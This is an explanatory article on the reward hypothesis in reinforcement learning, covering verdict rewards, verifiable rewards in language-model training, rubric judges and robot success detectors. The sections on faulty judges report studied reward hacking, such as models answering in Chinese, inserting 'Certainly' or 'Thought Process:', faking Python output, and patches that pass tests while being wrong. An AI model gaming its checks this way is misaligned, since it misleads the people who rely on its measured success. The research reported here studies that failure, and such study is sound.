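# The reward hypothesis: when a goal can be specified by a reward signal

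## What the reward hypothesis says

The reward hypothesis comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, the reward. According to the hypothesis, any goal, from winning a game to keeping a kitchen clean, amounts to making the total of some such signal as large as possible on average. If that is right, a person who wants a machine to pursue a goal can always specify it with a rule that assigns numerical rewards.

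The reward hypothesis is the claim that everything people mean by "goals and purposes" can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected value of "the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) trace it to a 2004 web page by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a 2017 lecture by Michael Littman and the 2018 edition of Sutton's textbook with Andrew Barto. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in the university lecture *Reinforcement Learning*, credit the wording to Sutton and Littman.

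### The setting, with chess as the example

An agent is a system that observes and acts, and everything it interacts with is its environment. For example, an agent that plays chess observes the position (the state) at each turn and chooses a move (the action). The opponent is part of the environment, and the opponent's reply produces the next state. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does, such as from positions to moves or to probabilities of moves. The sequence of states and actions in one whole game is a history. After each step the agent receives a reward, which is 0 while the game is still going and, at the end, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

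A Markov decision process (MDP) models a task as states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, where what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include any history that affects what happens next. In chess, for example, the state needs more than the positions of the pieces, because a player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time and can castle only if the king and rook have never moved.

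The return is the sum of rewards over a run, usually discounted:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{k+1}$$

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step into the future. For a task that never ends, a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ). A chess game ends, so γ can be 1, and the return is then the final score.

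The discount factor γ changes the goal. With γ = 0.99, a win on the agent's 40th move has a return of about 0.68 and a win on its 60th about 0.55. If one line of play wins on move 40 with probability 0.85 and otherwise draws, and another wins for certain on move 60, the risky line has the higher expected return, 0.57, even though anyone who simply wanted to win would choose the certain one.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

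Nobody can test the hypothesis until the everyday phrase "goals and purposes" has a definite meaning. Bowling and colleagues take a goal to be a preference relation, which specifies, for two options, which is at least as good. Their options are finite histories and gambles over finite histories. On this account, a chess player's goal is a ranking of whole games. The opponent is not part of the goal and only limits which games can happen. Ranking policies instead leads to different answers, as a later section explains. Sutton's own notion of having a goal is looser than either. According to Matuschak's summary in *Rich Sutton*, Sutton asks in a 2016 essay whether a thermostat has a goal, and adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to see the system that way.

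"Expected value" means the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. With γ = 1, the chess agent's expected return is its probability of winning minus its probability of losing. A policy that wins 55% of its games and loses the rest scores 0.10, and a policy that always draws scores 0. But a player who needs only a draw to take the match would prefer the policy that always draws. Giving a reward of +1 for a draw as well easily fixes this case. Some attitudes to risk are harder to capture by changing the rewards, which is one reason the hypothesis is contested.

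The "cumulative sum" can be a plain total, a discounted total or an average per step, and Bowling and colleagues even let the discount factor vary from one step to the next. In each case, a run is evaluated by combining the rewards received along the way. Most of the theory also requires a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step, not on earlier history. This is restrictive even for simple goals. If a tourist wants to see Paris once, a Markov reward of +1 for being in Paris would reward a second visit too, unless the state records the first.

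"Scalar" means a single number, so a designer who cares about both speed and safety must decide how much speed makes up for a given loss of safety and build that trade-off into the reward.

People most often skip the word "received", which is ambiguous. Bowling and colleagues distinguish a reward that the agent could compute from its own observations, so that the goal belongs to the agent, from a reward that an outside observer supplies, so that the goal belongs to a designer who may see things the agent does not. In both cases the agent must not be able to set the reward at will, or it would have no task. Reward is also not a feeling such as pleasure or pain. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, reports on a 2023 session with Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas that made this distinction, using the example of an athlete who trains through pain for a later achievement. Sutton and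 Haas did not fully agree on how reward relates to pleasure and pain.

### Three readings

That leaves "well thought of", and most of the disagreement about the hypothesis goes back to it. People have meant at least three things:

- The optimality reading: for any behaviour that someone wants, some reward makes that behaviour optimal.
- The ranking reading: for any goal, some reward ranks all behaviour, good and bad, exactly as the goal does.
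- The practical reading: writing down a reward is a good way for people to state what they want.

The optimality reading is close to trivial, at least for one fixed policy that depends only on the state and never randomises. Call the wanted policy π\* and define

$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi^*(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In a task that goes on forever, with γ strictly between 0 and 1, following π\* earns 1 at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − γ). No policy can earn more than 1 per step, and any policy that departs from π\* in a state it actually reaches earns less, so π\* is optimal. For a game that ends, the rewards should instead be 0 for a right move and −1 for a wrong one. With 1 and 0, an agent could increase its return by making one wrong move that lengthened the game and allowed more right moves. The argument does not cover policies that have to randomise,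 because under a Markov reward such a policy can be optimal only if some policy that does not randomise is equally good.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, acknowledge in passing that a reward can in principle be designed to encode any behaviour. But this construction is useless for stating a goal. For chess, the designer would need to know the right move in every position beforehand, and would then have no need for a learning agent.

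It also gets the ranking below the best policy badly wrong. If the chess agent receives a reward of 0 for each recommended move and −1 for any other, a player who follows the recommendations for 39 moves and then blunders into checkmate scores −1. A player who wins in 40 moves by an entirely different route scores −40, so the order has little to do with winning.

The ranking reading is the one to take seriously because the agent never reaches the optimal policy in any task of realistic size. In practice, the reward is used to rank imperfect policies. In chess, scores of +1, 0 and −1 for a win, draw and loss do this if the goal is wins minus losses. Whether every goal has such a reward is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on what the goal ranks and what the reward may depend on. Bowling and colleagues adopt the ranking reading and prove that a Markov reward exists exactly when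 the preference relation satisfies five axioms, which later sections discuss. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats this theorem as having settled the matter. That seems right for the mathematics, but a reader who thinks some good goals violate the axioms will take the theorem as a refutation of the hypothesis.

The practical reading is a claim about people and engineering that no theorem will settle. Sutton holds a similar view, and in an interview with the psychologist Stephen Hanson in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), he called reward "a modern way to formulate the goal". Silver and colleagues point out that a person can supply the reward as the agent goes along, with a thumbs-up or a survey answer, which covers "I'll know it when I see it" goals.

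Even a simple reward can fail to capture the designer's goal. Suppose a designer gives a robot +1 for leaving a maze and nothing otherwise, with no discounting. Every policy that eventually gets out has the same return, so the reward doesn't favor a faster escape. The designer wanted the robot to leave quickly, which a reward of −1 per step until it escapes would encourage. Lecture slides from McGill University on the Silver paper, *Reward is Enough*, say that finding the right reward function is surprisingly easy under certain circumstances. The slides cite 2021 work by David Abel and others, which makes the problem easier by assuming that the environment is a finite model and that the preferences are given in advance.

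The harshest criticism of the practical reading is in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which calls the hypothesis "a barrier to progress" on long, structured problems and proposes planning directly from goals, constraints and a model of the world, without a reward function. Its example is the video game Zelda, where success takes a long chain of subtasks and reward arrives rarely. According to the paper, nobody knows how to break the standard equations for expected return into levels that would solve a problem of that size, and maximising a single number also makes the solution impossible to interpret. These objections don't affect the ranking reading, since a reward of +1 for finishing Zelda is enough to state the goal. But it is fair to object that writing the goal this way gives the solver almost nothing to work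 with.

### Why the claim matters for artificial intelligence

In 1998 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Put this next to the reward hypothesis. If intelligence is the computational part of achieving goals, and every goal is a matter of maximising expected cumulative reward, then a sufficiently good reward maximiser is intelligent. Bowling and colleagues draw the consequence that solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI. They add that it may be necessary too, because a system that could achieve every goal would, at least implicitly, be maximising reward. Sutton told Hanson that a system with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition", and that the ability comes in degrees. (Cats, he thinks, are really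 intelligent.)

The optimality reading alone does not support the inference. If stating a goal means listing the right action in every state, the designer has already solved the problem, and the agent only has to look up the answer. Bowling and colleagues make much the same objection to defining goals by behaviour, because it reduces computation to carrying out the policy that defines the goal. The sufficiency claim is interesting only if people can state goals without knowing how to achieve them, as they can in chess.

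Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the reward hypothesis among the three assumptions they discuss in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, all of which they say have shaped the field. The other two are focusing on modelling environments more than agents, and treating learning as finding a solution to a task rather than as continual adaptation. They grant that all three have played an important role. The reward hypothesis fits closely with the view of learning as finding a solution, because a reward gives the agent a fixed problem and learning then looks like the search for its solution.

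### What "Reward is enough" adds

The reward hypothesis is often confused with the newer reward-is-enough hypothesis. "Reward is enough", by Silver and colleagues, proposes that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as "subserving the maximisation of reward". This is a claim about the abilities an agent develops while pursuing a goal, whereas the reward hypothesis is about whether rewards can represent all goals. A footnote in the paper warns against confusing the two.

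"Reward is Enough" argues that many different simple rewards would produce much the same abilities, because an agent cannot master a rich environment without them. A squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for winter and bluff other squirrels about where the cache is. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness has to tell clean forks from dirty ones, and perhaps persuade small children to make less mess. Neither is rewarded for perception or memory as such. The paper also conjectures that an agent that learns by trial and error could acquire these abilities in practice.

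Neither thesis implies the other. Some goals might have no reward that ranks behaviour correctly, yet an agent rewarded for reducing hunger or for cleanliness could still develop general intelligence. Conversely, every goal might have such a reward, yet maximising it in a dull environment might produce nothing of interest. The McGill slides suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better slogan, and note that most environments used in reinforcement learning research are not rich enough.

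The paper's main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 or −1 on the last move. Earlier researchers had worked separately on openings, shapes, tactics and endgames and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero learned all of these together and also discovered some new openings. This is good evidence for Go, where the rules define winning and the score captures it exactly. It is weaker evidence for language. The McGill slides concede that major advances in language came from training systems to predict the next word. One could score each prediction and call the score a reward, but that reward would be chosen to induce one particular ability, so it would support only the weak claim that Silver and colleagues set aside in favour of a stronger one.

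In *Scalar reward is not enough*, the best-known reply to *Reward is enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that a single number cannot account for some aspects of biological and computational intelligence, and that models with several explicit objectives do better. They also argue that even where a scalar reward does produce intelligent behaviour, building general AI on one carries unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical conduct. This second argument would hold even if the reward hypothesis were true, because it concerns what happens when the reward is slightly wrong. Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, interprets it more narrowly than its title suggests. He told Hanson that reward is enough "for the problem", and "not for the solution". An agent may well need an internal model of the world, and the reward drives it to build one.

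### Reward as definition and reward as hint

Designers use reward to define the task, but they also use it to speed up learning, and these two uses can conflict. A chess agent that receives only 1 for a win and −1 for a loss learns slowly, so a designer might add 0.1 for every point of material it captures (a pawn counts as 1, a queen as 9). An agent that captures 30 points of material and then gets checkmated now has a return of 3 − 1 = 2, while an agent that delivers checkmate without capturing anything has a return of 1. The reward for captures has become part of the goal and can outweigh the reward for winning.

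A hint can avoid this if it rewards changes in how promising the position is. Each state gets a number Φ(s), such as 0.1 times the agent's material advantage, with Φ set to 0 once the game is over. The hint then adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the discounted sum of these extra rewards, each intermediate term cancels against the next, leaving only −Φ of the starting position. That is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The agent still gets an immediate signal that taking the queen was probably a good idea.

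In nature, one quantity may define the goal while another guides behaviour. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues take an evolutionary view, in which there is pressure towards reward functions that lead to evolutionary success across environments. A squirrel, for example, acts on hunger, but its success is measured by its offspring. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* describes a similar split in bacteria, between a terminal goal that operates across generations and instrumental goals, such as keeping acidity steady, that operate within a lifetime. A reward that guides behaviour is good if it leads to the right results, and it can do that without ranking behaviour as the goal does. An agent trained on some reward may therefore do what its designer wanted even if the reward did not express the designer's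 goal.

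## Turning verdicts of success and failure into a reward

Nobody can write down exactly how to play master-level chess or run a national power grid, but people can judge how well an attempt went. In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich give these as typical tasks for reinforcement learning. People can teach a machine to read handwriting by supplying thousands of correctly read letters, but with the power grid they can only score what the machine tries. Barto and Dietterich compare this to walking around with a mobile phone in search of reception and asking "Do you hear me now?" The reply tells the caller how good the current spot is, but not where to go next.

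The simplest score is a verdict, a judgement that one finished attempt succeeded or failed.

### Paying 1 for success

Let h be the history of one finished attempt, and let V(h) be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The designer pays a reward of 0 at every step except the last, and V(h) at the last. With no discounting (γ = 1), the return is V(h), so the expected return of a policy π is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] = 1 \cdot P_\pi(\text{success}) + 0 \cdot P_\pi(\text{failure}) = P_\pi(\text{success}).$$

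A policy that succeeds more often has a higher expected return, so the reward ranks good and bad policies correctly, and the designer does not need to know how to succeed. Rewards of a for success and b for failure give the same ranking as 1 and 0 whenever a is greater than b, because the expected return is then b + (a − b)P(success). In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) likewise treat a goal that is a true-or-false statement about a history by valuing each policy at the probability that the statement is true.

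Discounting can change this ranking, as it did for the two lines of play in chess. With γ = 0.99, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time after 50 steps scores 0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.54. One that succeeds 80% of the time after 5 steps scores 0.8 × 0.99⁵, or about 0.76, although it fails twice as often. The slower policy scores higher only if γ is above about 0.997. If every attempt lasts equally long, discounting doesn't change the ranking, because it reduces the reward for every success by the same factor.

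### What has to be true of the goal

The attempt has to end, because one that never ends receives no verdict and its return is 0. If failure also earns 0, stalling counts as failing, which is usually what the designer wants. But if success earns +1 and failure −1, an agent that expects to fail more often than it succeeds does better by never finishing. A time limit prevents this but can cause mistakes of its own. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verdicts in language-model training, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that penalising answers that hit the length limit adds noise to the reward. Some goals, such as never letting a reactor overheat, have no last moment and need rules over unending histories, which a later section covers.

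The verdict must also depend only on what happened in that attempt. A goal such as "be unpredictable" fails this test, because no single game shows whether a player is unpredictable. Judging that requires a verdict on the whole policy, which a later section covers. Even in Go, somebody had to decide what counts as a win. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) points out that Go's rule sets give different results in rare cases, and that AlphaGo and its successors trained with the Tromp–Taylor rules because those rules give every game a computable score.

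A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure treats all successes as equal and all failures as equal. A robot that puts a cup on a shelf in five seconds earns the same reward as one that takes five minutes, and a robot that leaves the cup on the table earns the same as one that throws it at a child. A designer who cares about these differences needs more than two reward values.

Probability of success also has to be the right way to compare policies. Suppose a mathematician wants solutions to two problems and can run a program several times on each. One policy solves each problem with probability 0.5 per try. Another always solves the first problem and never the second. Both succeed on half of their tries on average, so they get the same average reward. But with four tries per problem, the first policy solves about 94% of the problems on average, while the second still solves 50%. *Rate or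 Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) cites findings that training language models on verdicts mainly raises success on the first try and can shrink the range of problems they solve in many tries.

The judge, whether a person or a program, has to see what matters. Most of the trouble in practice comes from this condition.

Finally, for the reward to be Markov, the state has to record whatever the verdict depends on, such as the tourist's first visit to Paris. Subramani and colleagues observe that many reward models (functions fitted to human judgements) take only the latest step as input, so their designers assume without argument that this condition holds.

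### Answers, tests and proofs that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has become one of the main ways to improve the reasoning of large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A checking program compares the model's final answer with a known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and the verdict of success or failure is the reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method popular. DeepSeek had a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero write 16 answers to each question. For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a simple rule could compare it with the correct one. For a programming problem, the checker ran the code on prepared test cases. Training then compared each answer's reward rᵢ with those of the other answers to the same question:

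$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes answers with a positive A more probable and the others less probable. DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these updates, each on 32 questions, and gave the model no human-written reasoning to imitate during this training. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

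This set-up meets several of the conditions almost automatically. A cap on length ensures that every attempt ends. The state is the whole text so far, so it contains everything the checker needs, and the formula has no discount factor. DeepSeek also added an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags, so the total did not depend on correctness alone. But once nearly every answer has the right format, the format reward is the same across answers and no longer affects how they compare.

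Counting all successes alike caused problems with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the reward did not discourage this because a messy correct answer received as much as a clear one. For its next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the target language and accepted a slight loss of performance. An answer check also passes correct answers reached by bad reasoning, which matters if the goal is a valid argument rather than just the right number.

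Lean is a language for writing mathematics, with a proof checker that verifies every step of a proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the usual reward in this field as a binary signal for a completed proof. To get enough problems for AlphaProof, Google DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million from ordinary language into Lean, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). AlphaProof later solved three problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest one.

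Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five sets of Lean problems. It reported 4,833 faults, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were vacuously true and others were impossible to prove. Someone therefore still has to check that Lean's verdict, however reliable, is about the right problem.

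### When success is rare

A reward given only for success can specify the goal perfectly, but the agent learns nothing from it until it succeeds. In DeepSeek's formula, if all 16 answers to a question fail, every rᵢ equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to the update. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, about 85% of groups contain no success. At 0.1%, that rises to about 98%, so training makes very little progress.

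Rad and colleagues derive an equation for how training proceeds in an idealised case with a perfect judge. If s is the model's probability of answering a given question correctly and η is the learning rate, then

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \eta \, [s(1-s)]^{3/2}.$$

Raising a small initial success probability s₀ to 50% takes a time of about 2/(η√s₀). If s₀ is a hundred times smaller, this takes ten times longer, and if s₀ is exactly 0, the probability never rises. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training strengthens ways of reasoning that a model already uses occasionally, but cannot reliably add new ones.

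That conclusion is a little too strong, because the equation treats each question separately, while a real model can apply what it learns from one question to another. AlphaProof uses this by training on variants of a hard problem as well as on the original, so that a proof of a variant can supply the missing signal.

Designers can also reward progress along the way, as OpenAI's team did for its agents in the video game Dota 2, using rewards designed by game experts. Mathewson recounts that when the team instead trained an agent only on wins and losses, the agent learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while in the middle of training. Rewards for progress can change the goal, though, as the points for captured pieces did in chess.

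### Judges that make mistakes

Suppose the judge passes a fraction t of real successes and a fraction f of failures, and that these rates are the same for all behaviour. A policy that really succeeds with probability p then has an expected reward of

$$t\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p.$$

The expected reward is a straight line in p with slope J = t − f, which statisticians call Youden's index. As long as J is positive, a policy that succeeds more often still earns more. For example, if a judge passes 80% of successes and 30% of failures, a policy that succeeds 60% of the time has an expected reward of 0.60, and one that succeeds 70% of the time has an expected reward of 0.65. If J is 0, all policies earn the same. If J is negative, policies that succeed more often earn less.

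Training mostly behaves as the formula predicts. Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python code and corrupted the verdicts at random. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi's collected results include a study that reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions, so that J was only 0.2. The model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct verdicts. But a model from a different family collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so preserving the ranking does not guarantee that an agent will learn it in the time available.

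The formula breaks down when the judge's errors depend on how the agent behaves. Take a judge who passes 95% of real successes, no plain failures, and 60% of failures that look like successes. Two policies come before this judge:

| Policy | Real successes | Convincing failures | Plain failures | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 |
| Showy | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.775 |

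The showy policy receives more reward, even though it succeeds less often. The judge is better than chance on both policies, with J = 0.95 on the honest one and J = 0.35 on the showy one. A positive J is therefore not enough, and the judge's error rates must also be the same, or nearly the same, across all the policies the agent might adopt.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by building mistakes into a judge on purpose. They trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the true answer is always available for comparison. With an accurate judge, both models went from about 20% correct to about 90%. The faulty judges led to very different results:

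- One judge rejected every correct answer written in English. Both models found a way around it. One learned to answer in Chinese, and the other padded its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Accuracy then rose, only later than usual.
- Another judge passed answers that were merely close. By about step 50, it was passing nearly all wrong answers, so almost every answer earned the same reward and learning stalled below the normal level.
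- A third judge passed anything that contained the word "Certainly". The model put the word at the start and did the sum more or less as before, and accuracy levelled off too early.
- A fourth judge passed anything that contained the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output. According to Gupta and Joshi, this run ended at 0.6% correct, against 85.6% with an accurate judge.

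Rewarding "Certainly" and rewarding "python" had different effects because of what else the answers contained. Answers that began with "Certainly" tended to contain sound arithmetic, while answers with Python code did not, so rewarding the code trained the model out of doing sound arithmetic. No one could have predicted this from the judge's initial error rate. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues made the judge accept near misses on only one side of the true answer. This judge made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted near misses on both sides, but training turned out worse.

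They also tried mixing in accurate verdicts. Using the accurate judge at one step in ten was enough to prevent the stalls, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step. These experiments used small models and one kind of arithmetic, so the exact numbers will not carry over to other tasks.

Real checkers make both kinds of mistake. Programs that compare final answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct, many of them written in an unexpected way. Software tests mostly err by accepting wrong solutions. For 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was already known to be wrong. Language models that act as judges also tend to accept wrong answers, and some of their mistakes are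 easy to trigger. One judge often passed answers that opened with a phrase typical of reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs had become "Thought Process:". This is an example of reward hacking, which a later section covers.

A model's test score can rise even when the verdicts used to train it are uninformative. In one study in the survey, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on a mathematics test after training on random rewards, which have J = 0, and 29.1 points after training on correct ones. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the reason, and one suspicion is that the model had already seen the test questions. The result weakens the evidence in the survey because 44 of the 46 studies that train a model use a Qwen model.

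### Rubrics: splitting the verdict into items

For an answer to a medical question, a single verdict of success or failure is too crude, and no program can check it against a key. A rubric instead lists things that a good answer should contain, each with a weight, and a language model judges each item separately. If gₖ is 1 when the answer meets item k and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is the weight of the item, the reward in the simplest case is

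$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose a rubric's items are "tells the patient to seek urgent care" (weight 5), "names the likely cause" (weight 3) and "explains what to expect" (weight 2). An answer that meets only the first two items gets a score of 0.8. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a rubric with only one item gives the ordinary verdict of success or failure.

With rubrics, successes no longer have to count alike, but the designer has to choose weights. Rubrics also change how policies rank, so that one that always scores 0.6 now beats one that scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. This is reasonable only if partial answers are useful. Rubrics can also supplement checkable verdicts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports one study in which combining exact checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked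 better than using either alone.

A judge that marks each rubric item separately still makes mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on 12,519 medical questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one, and had three more capable models re-mark the answers. Every 25 training steps, they checked the items that the judge had newly begun to credit, and counted an item as wrongly credited if all three models rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of these items that were wrongly credited rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical mistakes were crediting a two-part item when the answer covered only one part, or crediting a claim that the answer never made.

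A judge that applies a rubric perfectly still misses whatever the rubric leaves out. When Mahmoud and colleagues showed the same three models the rubric, the models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of the medical questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, and less than 9% was on errors and other things to avoid. Listing all the ways an answer might mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should mention. The gap is too large to dismiss, although the three models that served as the standard may share blind spots and each configuration had only one training run.

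A model trained with a flawed judge does not always learn to exploit the judge's flaws. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for planting known biases in a judge and observing how they affect training. Gupta and Joshi report that the model learned to exploit six of the eight planted biases, after between 68 and 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

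### Success detectors for robots

A robot learning to put a ring on a peg needs a signal when the ring is on. Often a person watches every attempt and presses a key to give that signal. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to replace this person with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input.

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained such a detector on 52,598 recorded attempts. It estimates the probability that an attempt succeeded from the instruction, ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 95.2% on 268 new attempts by a familiar type of robot. On 459 attempts from laboratories and robots that were new to it, its balanced accuracy was 78.2%, slightly below the 79.4% of the model Chen had started from. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with only four frames, reached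 93.3% on the first set and 77.8% on the second.

Youden's index, J, is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, which gives about 0.90 on the familiar robot and 0.56 on the unfamiliar ones. Both values are well above zero, so by the earlier formula the detector would rank policies correctly in both settings if its error rates were the same for all behaviour. The important question is whether they are the same. Chen has not yet used the detector as a reward for training.

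In Chen's results on the unfamiliar robots, a randomly chosen successful attempt got a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one 89% of the time. This fell to about 78% when the scores were based on final frames alone. The last image often doesn't show whether the robot did the task, so a Markov reward that depended only on that image would lose information.

A detector may not need special training. *TOPReward* (2026) scores an attempt using the probabilities that an ordinary vision-language model assigns to its next word, such as "yes" when asked whether the task is complete. Across 279 attempts, a successful attempt scored higher than a failed one 96.5% of the time.

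Some groups have trained real robots with learned verdicts. The detector in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) replaced the human key press on three tasks: closing a drawer, picking up an apple and stacking a cube. Success rates rose steadily and people had to step in less and less. A rival reward model, Robo-Reward, had difficulty telling successes from near-successes like the convincing failures in the earlier example, so the robot trained with it did not improve reliably.

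The model in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from Shanghai AI Lab, also addresses the problem of rare success. It estimates how much closer each step has brought the robot to the goal and signals when the task is done, so the reward is no longer purely a verdict of success or failure. On four tasks, success rates rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts, which is quick for a physical robot.

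Some videos can't be judged a success or a failure. Chen asked one person to label 200 videos that robot hobbyists and researchers had made public, and 65 were too unclear to judge because the object was out of view or the video stopped too early. A better detector won't help with these, because the evidence is not in the video.

### Success that the agent cannot observe

An agent may care about things it never sees. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone's life in Africa. If the donation works, Alice will probably never know.

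Some goals of this kind are impossible to learn. Kosoy describes a world with two states, one worth 1 per step and the other worth 0, that look the same to the agent. One of the agent's two actions always leads to the good state and the other always leads to the bad one, but the agent doesn't know at the start which is which. Since it observes the same thing whatever it does, it can never learn from experience which action is right.

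One fix is to give the agent the reward it should expect given what it has observed. This preserves the expected return of every policy, and so the ranking of policies, but it hides regret, the gap between the agent's return and that of an agent that knew the world from the start. If the two possibilities in Kosoy's example are equally likely, the expected reward is 1/2 at every step. With γ = 0.9, every policy then has a return of 5 and regret appears to be zero, even though an agent that knew which action was right would have a return of 9.5 in real reward.

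Kosoy's solution allows only rewards that depend on differences some experiment could reveal. This permits Alice's goal, because somebody could measure whether people in Africa are alive and well, but excludes caring about an undetectable being whose condition affects nothing. Kosoy proves that for every permitted reward, some experiment eventually ends and gives an estimate of the reward that is correct on average. Suppose a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold but does not know whether gold is heavier than silver, so it cannot tell whether it is succeeding. It can find out with an experiment, such as weighing a few balls or asking a person for a verdict.

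Experiments take time and can undo the success they measure. Kosoy imagines a machine that makes paperclips inside a closed box. Opening the shutter to look inside sends the machinery out of control and ruins the paperclips, so the agent has to check often enough to learn without checking so often that it gets nothing done. Kosoy shows that when the expected length of an experiment is bounded, the agent can still learn, meaning that its average regret per step goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Leaving aside a logarithmic factor, the bound on regret shrinks with the cube root of 1 − γ, which is a weaker guarantee than the square root for a reward the agent can see.

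## From ranked outcomes to a utility

The designer of the robot that puts a cup on a shelf likes the cup on the shelf best, minds a little if it stays on the table and minds a lot if it breaks. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 follow that order, but so do 1, 0.7 and 0, and the two sets can favor different policies when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a careful policy puts the cup on the shelf half the time and otherwise leaves it on the table, while a bold policy puts it on the shelf 80% of the time and otherwise breaks it. The bold policy has the higher expected reward if the table outcome gets 0.5 (0.80 against 0.75), but the careful policy does if it gets 0.7 (0.85 against 0.80).

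A ranking of outcomes therefore isn't enough to determine the rewards. We also need to know how the designer ranks gambles. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that a ranking of gambles determines the numbers assigned to outcomes if it satisfies four conditions, or axioms.

### A goal as a ranking of gambles

Bowling and colleagues start from a finite set of observations and a finite set of actions. A history is a finite sequence of alternating observations and actions, o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ, and a gamble is a probability distribution over finitely many histories. If A and B are gambles, pA + (1 − p)B is the gamble that runs A with probability p and B otherwise. A goal is a relation ≽ on gambles, where A ≽ B means A is at least as good as B, A ≻ B means A is strictly better, and A ∼ B means the two are equally good.

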